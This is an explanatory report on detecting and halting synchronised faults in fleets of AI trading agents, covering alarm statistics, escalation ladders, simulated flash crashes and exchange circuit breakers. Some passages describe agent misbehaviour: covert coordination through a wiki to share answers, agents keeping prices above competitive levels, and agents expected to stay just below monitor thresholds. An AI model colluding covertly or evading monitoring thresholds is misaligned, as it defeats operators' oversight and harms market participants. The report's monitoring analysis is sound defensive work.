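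Orders that reduce risk should not have to share an allowance with orders that add it. In one 48-hour period, DXAP's software opened 35 positions, but a quota error prevented it from attaching protective stop orders to 24 of them, and it did not try again. Barton and colleagues propose a single order that both opens and protects a position, so that if one part fails, neither goes through. Operators can also reserve part of the rate limit for cancellations and for orders that reduce risk.

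## When should an alarm about synchronised behaviour trigger action?

An operator should act on an alarm when the probability of a fault, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the loss that acting would cause. Real faults are rare, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as slowing the agents down. A full halt needs stronger evidence, unless the possible loss is very large.

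### Why a fleet can go wrong while every agent looks normal

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an imaginary company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15. A separate team monitors each group, with an alarm that goes off at 2.0 standard deviations from normal.

| Group | What changed | Standard deviations from normal |
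|---|---|---|
| General support | Passed 13% of cases to technical specialists, up from 12% | 1.1 |
| Technical specialists | Passed 19% of cases to senior specialists, up from 18% | 1.3 |
| Account management | Almost nothing | Within the normal range |

No alarm goes off, but 18% of customer contacts are being passed between groups in a loop. For example, a customer complains about paying for a service that doesn't work. General support sends the case to a technical specialist, who finds a billing error and sends it to account management. Account management sends it back because the service has to work before anyone can correct the bill. Such a case takes five steps instead of one or two. A monitor that followed cases between groups would show a deviation of 4.2.

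Nguyen and colleagues made up these figures, and they aren't quite consistent. Every loop starts when general support passes a case on, which it does only 13% of the time. The mechanism is still plausible, because the fault lies in the route between the groups, which none of the three teams can see.

A fault can also hide because it changes each agent only slightly. Suppose every agent shifts in the same direction by d of its own standard deviations. For the fleet's total, the shift is

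**fleet deviation = d × √(effective number of independent agents)**

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is far too small to notice in one agent, but if 1,000 independent agents all shift by that much, their average moves by 6.3 of its own standard deviations. If the agents normally have a correlation of 0.1, the fleet is equivalent to only 9.9 independent agents, and the same shift moves the average by only 0.6 of its standard deviations. Correlation also makes a fleet's faults harder to detect, because the agents often move together when nothing is wrong.

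Experiments also suggest that tests of single agents are a poor guide to how a population will behave. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) placed a minority that always argued for one decision in a population of language-model agents. Alerts that an isolated agent judged almost identically led to sharply different results in the population. The population's behaviour before the minority was added predicted how far it would shift, so an operator can estimate this weakness in advance by testing the agents together.

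### What to watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents taking the same action in a window | A rush into or out of one asset | Busy periods, when many agents act anyway |
| Net flow (purchases minus sales) | Pressure on the price | A few very large accounts |
| Correlation of actions across agents | Growing likeness over days or weeks | A run of important news |
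| Unusually stable prices | Sellers that have stopped competing | A calm market |

Competing sellers normally change their prices as costs and demand change. Prices that stay stable through such changes need their own alarm, because an alarm for sudden bursts of activity would miss them. Electricity regulators already look for prices that bunch together and for several producers holding back supply at once. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes similar checks on agents' prices, bids and use of resources.

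Agents' explanations are a weaker signal than their actions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. Losses are also an unreliable signal. In another study the paper covers, the median successful attack on a team of trading agents caused no financial loss, so an alarm based on losses would have missed many compromised decisions.

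### How a bad baseline creates a pattern

Each of these signals needs a baseline, an estimate of how often agents would act alike by chance. This can easily go wrong, as a real incident shows. For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to share answers to timed research tasks.

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether the timing of the edits revealed the coordination. The test counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents, and compared this number with the result of shuffling the agents' names at random.

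An error in the program made the first result look like strong evidence of coordination, with a p-value of about 0.0005. The program had already discarded every pair made by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and no shuffle could match that. In the corrected test, different agents made 24,052 of 27,162 pairs, significantly fewer than chance would produce. Agents mostly returned to pages they were already editing.

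Yet the agents were coordinating. About 32% of all edits contained the kind of language they used to pass messages, such as "relay" and "cohort". The faulty test exaggerated this coordination, and the corrected test missed it because long editing sessions by single agents dominated the timing data. Operators should therefore monitor several signals, including any messages between agents that they can read.

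Including eight busy pages, one of them the wiki's front page, also inflated the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. The equivalent in trading would be a popular stock or the first minutes after the market opens. In both cases, many agents trade without influencing each other. A sensible baseline for each window would be earlier windows for the same asset at the same time of day.

### True news and shared faults look alike at first

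Suppose a headline says that a company has lost its largest customer. Within a minute, 400 of a fleet's 1,000 agents sell the shares, and the price falls 3%. The operator would see the same thing whether the headline was true or false. The falling price does not confirm the headline either, since the agents' own selling caused part of the fall.

Better evidence takes longer to arrive:

- **Other sources.** A second news service may carry the story, or the company may deny it.
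- **Other investors.** If the news is true, people outside the fleet should sell too, though some will sell only because the price is falling.
- **The later price.** A price that recovers once the fleet stops selling suggests that the news was false.
- **A replay.** The operator can run copies of the agents without the headline. If they no longer sell, the headline was the cause, and the operator knows what to check.

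A single replay can mislead. In one test covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. An operator would therefore need to replay many agents and compare the proportions that sell.

Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental challenge of monitoring is telling coordination from mere correlation. An operator doesn't always need to tell them apart before acting. Spreading out the agents' orders can help whether the news that prompted them is true or false. Stopping the agents is riskier, because customers may then be unable to sell if bad news is true.

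### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet has a real fault in 1 of every 1,000 five-minute windows. Its alarm catches 95% of the faults and goes off by mistake in 1% of normal windows. Out of a million windows:

- 1,000 contain a fault, and the alarm catches 950 of them.
- 999,000 are normal, and the alarm goes off in 9,990 of them.

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of windows with a fault, d the share of faults that the alarm catches, and f the share of normal windows in which it goes off, then

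**probability that an alarm is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)**

Catching every fault would barely change the result. Reducing false alarms makes a much larger difference:

| False alarms, as a share of normal windows | Real alarms per million windows | False alarms per million windows | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

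In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intruders. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues that security researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. The developers preferred to let analysts sort through the extra alarms, since a stricter detector might miss real attacks. That works when an alarm only sends a case to a person, but it would be expensive if every alarm stopped a fleet.

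A second check of a different kind can help a lot. Suppose the operator looks for the headline in another news feed, and it is missing in 80% of real faults but only 5% of false alarms. Of the 10,940 alarms, 760 real ones and about 500 false ones would have the headline missing, so finding it missing raises the probability of a fault from 9% to 60%. Waiting for the same alarm to go off again would help less, because whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause another.

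### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability of a fault, L the loss that acting would avoid if the fault is real, and C the cost of acting. Acting saves pL on average and costs C, so it is worthwhile when

**p × L > C**

L includes only the damage that the operator can still prevent. If the agents have already sold most of their shares, a halt prevents little damage, even if the total loss is large.

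The same calculation can compare several responses. The table below uses made-up dollar figures for a fleet whose fault would cost $1 million if nobody acted. The last column gives the probability above which each response is better than the one before it.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the fault is real | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | About $0 | $0 | Always |
| Slow the agents' orders | $2,000 | $400,000 | 0.5% |
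| Block trading in the affected asset | $20,000 | $700,000 | 6% |
| Halt the whole fleet | $100,000 | $900,000 | 40% |

The threshold for each action is its extra cost divided by the extra loss it avoids. For the full halt, that is $80,000 / $200,000, or 40%. A first alarm has a 9% chance of being real, which is enough to justify blocking the affected asset. If the second check raises that probability to 60%, the operator should halt the fleet.

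If a halt were the only option, it would be worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeded 11% ($100,000 / $900,000). The threshold rises to 40% because blocking one asset already avoids most of the loss. An operator with no partial measures would have to either halt far too often or let many faults run.

The ladder also lets the operator act before it knows what is wrong. If a real fault costs $50,000 a minute and the probability of one is 9%, ten minutes of checking before acting would cost about $45,000 on average. Blocking the asset costs less, so the operator should block it first and investigate afterwards. The estimate of the probability doesn't need to be precise, since the best response in this example is the same anywhere between 6% and 40%.

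The costs are harder to estimate on the days that matter most, because true bad news sets off alarms and also makes a halt more expensive for customers who want to sell. The operator may also act too late because it ignores losses to other people, such as investors outside the fleet.

### Ladders that researchers have proposed

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a tiered system for a controlled market where agents trade with each other. Monitors would look for high volatility, a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response could start with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents or parts of the market. The strongest response would be a pause on all non-essential activity. A pause would automatically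 trigger analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose this system for large future networks of agents, but they give no numerical thresholds and did not test it. Idowu and colleagues propose similar graded responses to suspected collusion, based on the monitor's confidence. A low-confidence flag leads to closer scrutiny, a medium-confidence flag to an audit and perhaps restricted communication, and a high-confidence flag to sanctions.

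### Thresholds that operators have published

The clearest published numbers come from coding agents. In both of the leading examples, a separate check reviews risky actions and can block them.

| Agent | What triggers the stop | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | The agent goes back to asking the user for approval |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3 blocks in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent's current turn ends |

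The Claude Code rule comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and the Codex rule from OpenAI's documentation. Both start with a block and move to a stop only after repeated blocks. A block is often enough. In its internal use, OpenAI found that Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of blocks.

The second part of each rule works differently. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. At 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would be blocked about twenty times in 5,000 actions, so a very long session could trigger the stop by its length alone. Codex's rule avoids this because it counts only recent reviews.

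Neither rule counts blocks across a fleet. If a shared fault caused 1,000 agents to each hit two blocks in a row, there would be 2,000 blocks and no agent would be stopped. A fleet-wide counter would easily catch this, because 1,000 agents that each take ten actions a minute would normally produce only about 40 mistaken blocks a minute. No operator of AI agents appears to have published a threshold for synchronised behaviour across its whole fleet.

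### How thresholds fail

A threshold based on calm periods can produce many false alarms on a volatile day. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of buying a certain stock in any window. If they act independently, about 50 will buy, with a standard deviation of 7. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 71 buyers, which should rarely happen. But if the correlation between agents rises to just 0.01, the standard deviation grows to 23, and the alarm goes off in roughly 18% of windows. Raising the threshold for every day would make the alarm less sensitive when the market is calm. Separate baselines for calm and volatile markets work better, though a new kind of fleet may have no volatile days on record.

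Agents may also learn where a fixed threshold is. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below it, for example by spacing out their transactions, and recommend changing the metrics and hiding the exact triggers. An agent can also find the limit unintentionally if it keeps trying smaller orders until one goes through. But customers can't plan for a halt if they don't know what triggers it. An operator could publish the possible responses and vary the exact trigger within a stated range.

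An untested alarm may never go off. One of Murtuza's programs found no matches for 5,217 recorded deletions because the same page names appeared in different forms in two files. Once fixed, it matched 3,969 of them. An operator whose alarm had the same bug would have seen falsely reassuring zeros. The simplest protection is to plant a false headline in a copy of the fleet that trades pretend money, and check that the alarm goes off and the agents slow down or stop.

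## Which automatic halts prevent a crash, and which make it worse?

In simulation, automatic halts that stop agents from trading prevent a crash, while stop-loss sales make it much worse. In one simulated market, 400 agents reacting to a false headline pushed the price down by about 9.6%. Freezing their orders cut the fall to 1.1%. When agents instead sold automatically at a 3% loss, most shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The test covers only one stock over one hour, so the mechanisms matter more than the exact percentages.

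### How three models trade on a headline

Wang and Saxena, in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, began by measuring how real models trade. They gave three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) the same 108 snapshots of a market and asked each one to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots combined three stocks with nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%. The agent had either just bought its 300 shares or was 3% down on them. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. Each model answered every snapshot three times.

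| | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells when the headline appears | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the headline, shares just bought | Never trades | Little or no selling | Buys after falls, in up to 67% of cases |
| Without the headline, shares down 3% | Never trades | Sells in 89% of cases after a 6% fall | Sells after falls, in up to 33% of cases |

When agents sold on the headline, they nearly always sold their whole position. The exact news mattered little, since DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold on a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation. They still sold when given a longer prompt that included summaries from analysts and a risk manager's advice to protect capital.

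The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold all their shares after a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after two false reports of explosions, one at the White House, tweeted from a hacked Associated Press account in 2013, and one at the Pentagon in 2023. Luna almost always held its shares in these two cases, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

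Gemini's answers to the 2013 tweet show why old hoaxes make a poor test. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often identified the hack. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had probably recalled the incident instead of assessing the claim, and recall would not help with a new hoax.

### The simulated market

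Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents into a market for one stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, which is roughly how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system, takes. The agents made their decisions at staggered times, and they bought and sold with the probabilities measured for one of the three models.

Selling lowered the price by $0.0004 a share in a calm market, so one agent's 300 shares moved it by 12 cents. The effect grew up to fivefold as the market became more volatile. Value traders pulled the price back by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it was below $100. A steady sale therefore pushes the price down until the value traders are buying as fast as the seller is selling:

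**fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80**

The researchers tested three shocks, each starting ten minutes into the hour:

- **A false headline.** The accounting report reaches about 93% of agents. Without any agents, the price falls by only 0.1%.
- **A sell program.** An outside investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%.
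- **An outside crash.** Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%.

They called a fall of at least 5% a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times.

### What the agents did

The false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of about 9.6%, whichever model they followed. The 400 agents together owned 120,000 shares, as many as the sell program sold, but they sold within about four minutes instead of ten.

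At that average speed, the formula gives a fall of just under $6. Bunched orders and growing price impact probably explain the rest. When the researchers kept price impact constant, 200 agents no longer caused a flash crash, though 400 still did.

In one run with 400 agents, nothing happened for four minutes after the headline. The price then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. On average, the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with investors who held their shares. Someone who bet against the stock and then posted the headline could have profited without hacking any of the agents.

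Agents can worsen a sell-off without a headline if their model reacts to falling prices. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the sell program led to a 6.7% fall, and the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. In one outside crash, the agents' orders arrived near the end of the initial selling and pushed the price from about $91 to $82. Luna's agents did not trade on prices alone, so they had no effect on either shock.

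The outside crash got worse, reaching 35.9%, when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four. More of them sold while the price was still falling, and the value traders had less time to absorb each wave of selling. A faster model therefore can't replace a halt that takes effect without waiting for the model to decide.

### Freezing orders and limiting losses

Wang and Saxena tested two automatic halts, both outside the model. An order freeze stops all the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of the price changes in a calm market. A hard loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and caps its holding at 300 shares. A third measure, source corroboration, lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

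The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, except in the first row.

| Control | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
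| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked best against the two price shocks because it reacted to the market before most agents could sell. It can't remove the outside seller's own effect, so the outside crash still reached 9.2%.

The loss limit acts later, once an agent has lost 3%. In the outside crash, it stopped agents before they could add to the fall. After the headline, many agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of runs still became flash crashes. The limit also did not fully contain the sell program, which by itself lowered the price by less than 3%.

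Halts that work independently of the language model are uncommon in published research. Wang and Saxena found none described in 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven of the designs had released code, and none of that code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's paper described a stop-loss, but its released code did not contain one.

### How a stop-loss can destroy the price

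A stop-loss sells an agent's shares when its loss reaches a set level, whereas the loss limit above leaves the agent holding them. This difference determined whether the control helped. At the same 3% threshold, stop-losses turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than 50%.

The market's settings show how this can happen. Suppose the agents bought at slightly different prices, so ten have a trigger at $97.00, ten at $96.90, and so on down to $93.10. An initial shock takes the price to $97.00. Even with price impact held at its calm level, the sales then proceed like this:

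| Step | Agents that reach their trigger | Shares they sell | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,000 | $95.80 |
| 2 | 120 | 36,000 | $81.40 |
| 3 | 270 | 81,000 | $49.00 |

Value traders can't stop this, because at $95.80 they buy about 336 shares a second while the agents are trying to sell 36,000. If the first ten agents had frozen at $97.00, they would have sold nothing, and the value traders could have pushed the price back up.

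Bainier, Fyon and colleagues (2026), in *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback*, derive a general condition for such a cascade. In dollars, it is roughly:

**price fall per share sold × extra shares sold per further dollar of fall > 1**

In the example, each further $1 fall in the price triggers the sale of 30,000 shares, which lowers the price by another $12. The ratio of the second fall to the first is 12, far above the threshold of 1.

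Spreading out the triggers would lower this number, but to bring it down to 1, the 400 agents' triggers would have to span about $48. In a market ten times deeper, $4.80 would be enough. This may help explain why parameter dispersion worked well in Kohli's simulation of large US stocks, though it could fail with a thinly traded stock.

Bainier and colleagues also show that the speed of a shock matters when the trigger follows a moving average of the price. If the average has a memory of one day, a steady fall of 1% a day leaves the price only about 1% below it. A sudden 6% fall leaves the price almost 6% below, because the average has had no time to adjust. False news could therefore start a cascade that an equally large but slower decline would not. If the trigger is fixed to the purchase price instead, a slow decline can set it off too. Their model is theoretical and does not estimate how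 often this happens.

Real markets provide some evidence for the mechanism. *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (Osler, 2002) found that stop-loss orders contributed to rapid, self-reinforcing moves in exchange rates. Forced liquidations in crypto markets work similarly. In October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Neither case shows that a fleet of AI agents would halve a price.

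Adding an order freeze to the simulation did not stop the outside crash from becoming a collapse in any of the 150 runs, because stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze. Operators often have good reason to exempt protective orders from a freeze, but a fleet's protective sales can be the main danger. An operator could exempt cancellations and put protective sales under a fleet-wide cap. Selling gradually might also help, as it did for drawdown rules in Kohli's simulation, but Wang and Saxena did not test a staged stop-loss.

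A frozen agent that trades with borrowed money, for example at a leverage of 5, can still lose its collateral, and the exchange will then close its position despite the freeze. A freeze therefore prevents forced sales only if the operator limits leverage before the shock.

### Why a second source stops only one shock

Source corroboration prevented the crash after the false headline because no agent acted on the headline. It made no difference to the sell program or the outside crash, where agents reacted to prices, because another news feed can't show whether an investor is selling for a good reason.

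The check also fails if the second source copies the first. On 7 April 2025, a false report that Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs briefly added an estimated $2.4 trillion to the value of US shares. Jones (2025) reports in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* that a popular X account attributed the claim to Reuters. According to GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), the post prompted discussion on CNBC, and Reuters then published the claim, citing CNBC. An agent could have counted the X account, CNBC and Reuters as three separate sources.

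A check that works for most agents may still leave too many able to sell. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the headline still caused a flash crash in 88% of runs. When it failed for a quarter of 800, between 80% and 100% of runs crashed, depending on the model. In both cases about 200 agents could act, which was enough to crash this market. With the order freeze and loss limit added, no run crashed even when the check failed for half of the agents.

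Checking who published a report is an even weaker safeguard, because the replayed hoaxes came through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts, all of which could have looked legitimate. A better rule would count only sources that had confirmed the claim independently, but that is hard to establish within minutes.

### Why the simulated exchange pause never started

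Wang and Saxena also added a simplified version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the US system that pauses trading in individual stocks. In the simulation, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stayed at that limit for 15 seconds, trading paused for five minutes.

This pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold gradually enough for the average to fall along with the price. For example, if the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its average over five minutes is:

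**(1 × $100 + 4 × $96) / 5 = $96.80**

The lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price has fallen 8% and is still just inside the limit. In the simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by an average of 8.2% with the exchange's limit and 9.6% without it.

Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, offer a useful test for such rules. In their simulated market, a halt could prevent a deep fall only if

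**permitted price change / time window < speed of the fall**

Some exchanges compared the current price with a single earlier price. With that method, a limit of 5% over five minutes would catch a steady fall faster than 1% a minute. If the current price is instead compared with the average over five minutes, the fall must be faster than about 2% a minute, because in a steady fall the average reflects the price about two and a half minutes earlier. That is close to the speed at which the agents' selling lowers the price. To trigger a halt, the fall must also last long enough to keep the price at the limit.

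Even when a pause is triggered, it can fail if selling resumes afterwards. In the outside crash, trading paused about twice in each run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Their orders remained pending during the pauses. In Mizuta and Yagi's market, the periods of mistaken orders and stop-loss selling ended during the pause. An operator should therefore cancel pending orders when freezing a fleet and have the agents decide again later.

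### What false halts cost

The freeze also stopped agents when nothing was wrong. The table shows the average number of these false halts in a calm hour with 400 agents. Luna's agents had none because they did not trade.

| Freeze threshold | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the lower threshold would stop Gemini's agents for about 24 minutes of a calm hour and DeepSeek's for about 6. Gemini caused more halts because it bought after small falls, and its trades moved the price. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations still kept the largest fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents, as long as the loss limit was also on.

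These false halts are unsurprising because the trigger is so sensitive. Based on a rough calculation from the market's settings, three standard deviations is about 20 cents. Two agents selling 300 shares each can move the price that far. In a real market, an attacker might also be able to freeze a fleet by selling a small number of shares.

The loss limit's holding cap also reduces trading in calm markets. With both halts on, Gemini's agents traded 4.1% of their holdings in a calm hour, down from 9.8%. This was partly because the cap equalled each agent's starting position, so agents could not add to their initial holdings. A cap of 600 shares avoided this restriction and barely changed how well the loss limit worked.

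### When the bad news is true

To test whether a halt traps customers in a stock that should fall, Wang and Saxena lowered the stock's true value by 8%, to $92. Without controls, 400 agents' selling drove the price down to about $82 or $83, and their owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who kept the stock. With the order freeze and loss limit, the price finished within 0.1% of the new true value.

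The halts protected owners here because the price recovered after the agents oversold. If a company is heading for bankruptcy, its value may keep falling for days, and selling early could save an owner a lot of money. The test therefore supports a short freeze after bad news but provides little evidence about longer ones. An operator could let owners sell by hand during a freeze, although many might do so at once.

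### Would the results hold in other markets?

The researchers varied the DeepSeek simulation in several ways. The table gives the share of headline runs that became flash crashes and the average largest fall in the outside crash.

| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original market | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
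| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Different decision cycles, 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Varying the timing helped most after the headline, which fits Kohli's finding that timing and rules matter more than the choice of provider. Part of the benefit may come from slower decisions, since the varied cycles averaged five and a half minutes instead of four. Even with varied cycles, 600 agents caused a flash crash in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented flash crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

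Giving agents different investor instructions did not always make the market safer, because variety can introduce a dangerous rule that the original fleet did not have. With one standard prompt, Luna's agents ignored falling prices. When the researchers told some of them to act as momentum traders, they turned the sell program into a flash crash in every run with 400 agents.

The freeze and loss limit kept the largest fall within 1.1 points of the level without agents in all 15 settings the researchers tried. In a separate check, the researchers replaced the table of measured decisions with live calls to Luna after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400, as it had with the table.

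The results for small price shocks are less certain because each model gave only nine answers per market state, and resampling those answers changed the results considerably. With 800 Gemini agents, the sell program caused a flash crash in anywhere from 0% to 100% of runs. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the outside crash stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%.

The number of agents needed also depends on the market's depth. Selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6% in this market, so it resembles the market for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, a headline crash took about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but those customers would all have to own the same stock and follow similar decisions.

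The agents are very simple and don't know the stock's true value, whereas the agents in Ross and colleagues' market did and usually traded towards it when their information was accurate. The value traders always know the true value and never run out of money. Real buyers might hesitate in a crash, which would deepen it or slow the recovery. Because every simulated agent had the same controls, the experiment does not show how well one broker's halt would work if other brokers' agents kept selling.

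## What do halts on real stock exchanges show?

A short halt can give buyers time to return, but a badly designed one can add to the selling. Prices recovered after a five-second pause in 2010, and the US market reopened smoothly after four halts in March 2020. China withdrew its market-wide breaker after four trading days. How much a halt helps is still uncertain, because exchanges stop trading only when prices are already moving abnormally.

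### The two US systems

Exchanges introduced the market-wide circuit breaker after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987. It stops trading in all US stocks and stock options at once. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), introduced in 2012, pauses one stock or fund at a time. The rules below come from the LULD Plan's website and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms.

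| | Market-wide breaker | Limit Up-Limit Down |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | S&P 500 index at the previous day's close | The security's average price over the past five minutes |
| Trigger | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | A move of 5% either way for large companies and some funds, 10% for most others |
| Length | 15 minutes at 7% or 13%, the rest of the day at 20% | 5 minutes, with a possible extension of 5 more |

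The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 pm, 35 minutes before the close.

Limit Up-Limit Down adds a short wait before trading stops. Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes. Nobody may then trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest price any seller asks drops to $23.75, buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price. If they don't, and the sellers don't cancel, trading in the shares stops on every exchange. A gradual fall may never trigger a pause, as happened in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

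### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast, according to the official summary in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). A fund manager's program was selling $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. In that time, investors reducing their positions sold about 80,000 contracts in total, and those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to buy the other 30,000.

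At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The chairman of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, testified that the software checks whether waiting stop orders could set each other off and move the price too far. It can therefore pause trading before such a cascade has run its course. After the pause, buyers returned and prices rose, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

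CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The timing fits, but this is a single case and the company has an interest in that conclusion. The pause lasted five seconds, which is long enough for conventional trading software to send new orders but not for a person to read the news. Language-model agents that make a decision every four or five minutes would need a much longer pause to reconsider their orders.

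Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. According to CME Group's account of the incident, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but orders then went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers. Some securities traded for as little as one cent.

The market-wide breaker did not stop any of this, because its first level at the time was a 10% fall and the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that level did not apply after 2:30 pm. Regulators later approved the lower thresholds and longer hours that apply today, along with pauses for single stocks.

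### Hundreds of separate pauses in August 2015

The single-stock system also worked poorly on 24 August 2015, during a global sell-off prompted by fears about China's economy. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, or about four each. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this while trading in the fund or many of its holdings is halted.

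In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a study for the US securities regulator (the SEC), Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined 926 ETFs, of which 231 paused. The quarter of funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that moved least closely. Pauses were also more common in funds where trading volume had jumped or where buy or sell orders had disappeared. The pause system was designed for trouble in one security, but it stopped hundreds of similar ones that day, with each pause timed separately.

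The study used pauses as a sign of extreme price moves, so it does not show how much harm the pauses did. But the rules could cause unnecessary pauses. If a security had no trades in the opening auction, the exchanges used the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices as the starting price.

Suppose a fund is worth $50, but at the open the best buyer offers $30 and the best seller asks $50. Early in the morning, the most traded funds could trade only within 10% of the midpoint, which here is $40, so trades could take place only between $36 and $44. As buyers returned, the price would rise to $44, and the fund's recovery would trigger a trading pause.

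The exchanges found that most halts occurred in securities with no opening trade, according to an SEC document. They changed the rule in July 2016, and the first price band for such securities is now based on the previous day's closing price. In the example, the band would run from $45 to $55 and the fund could trade at its proper value.

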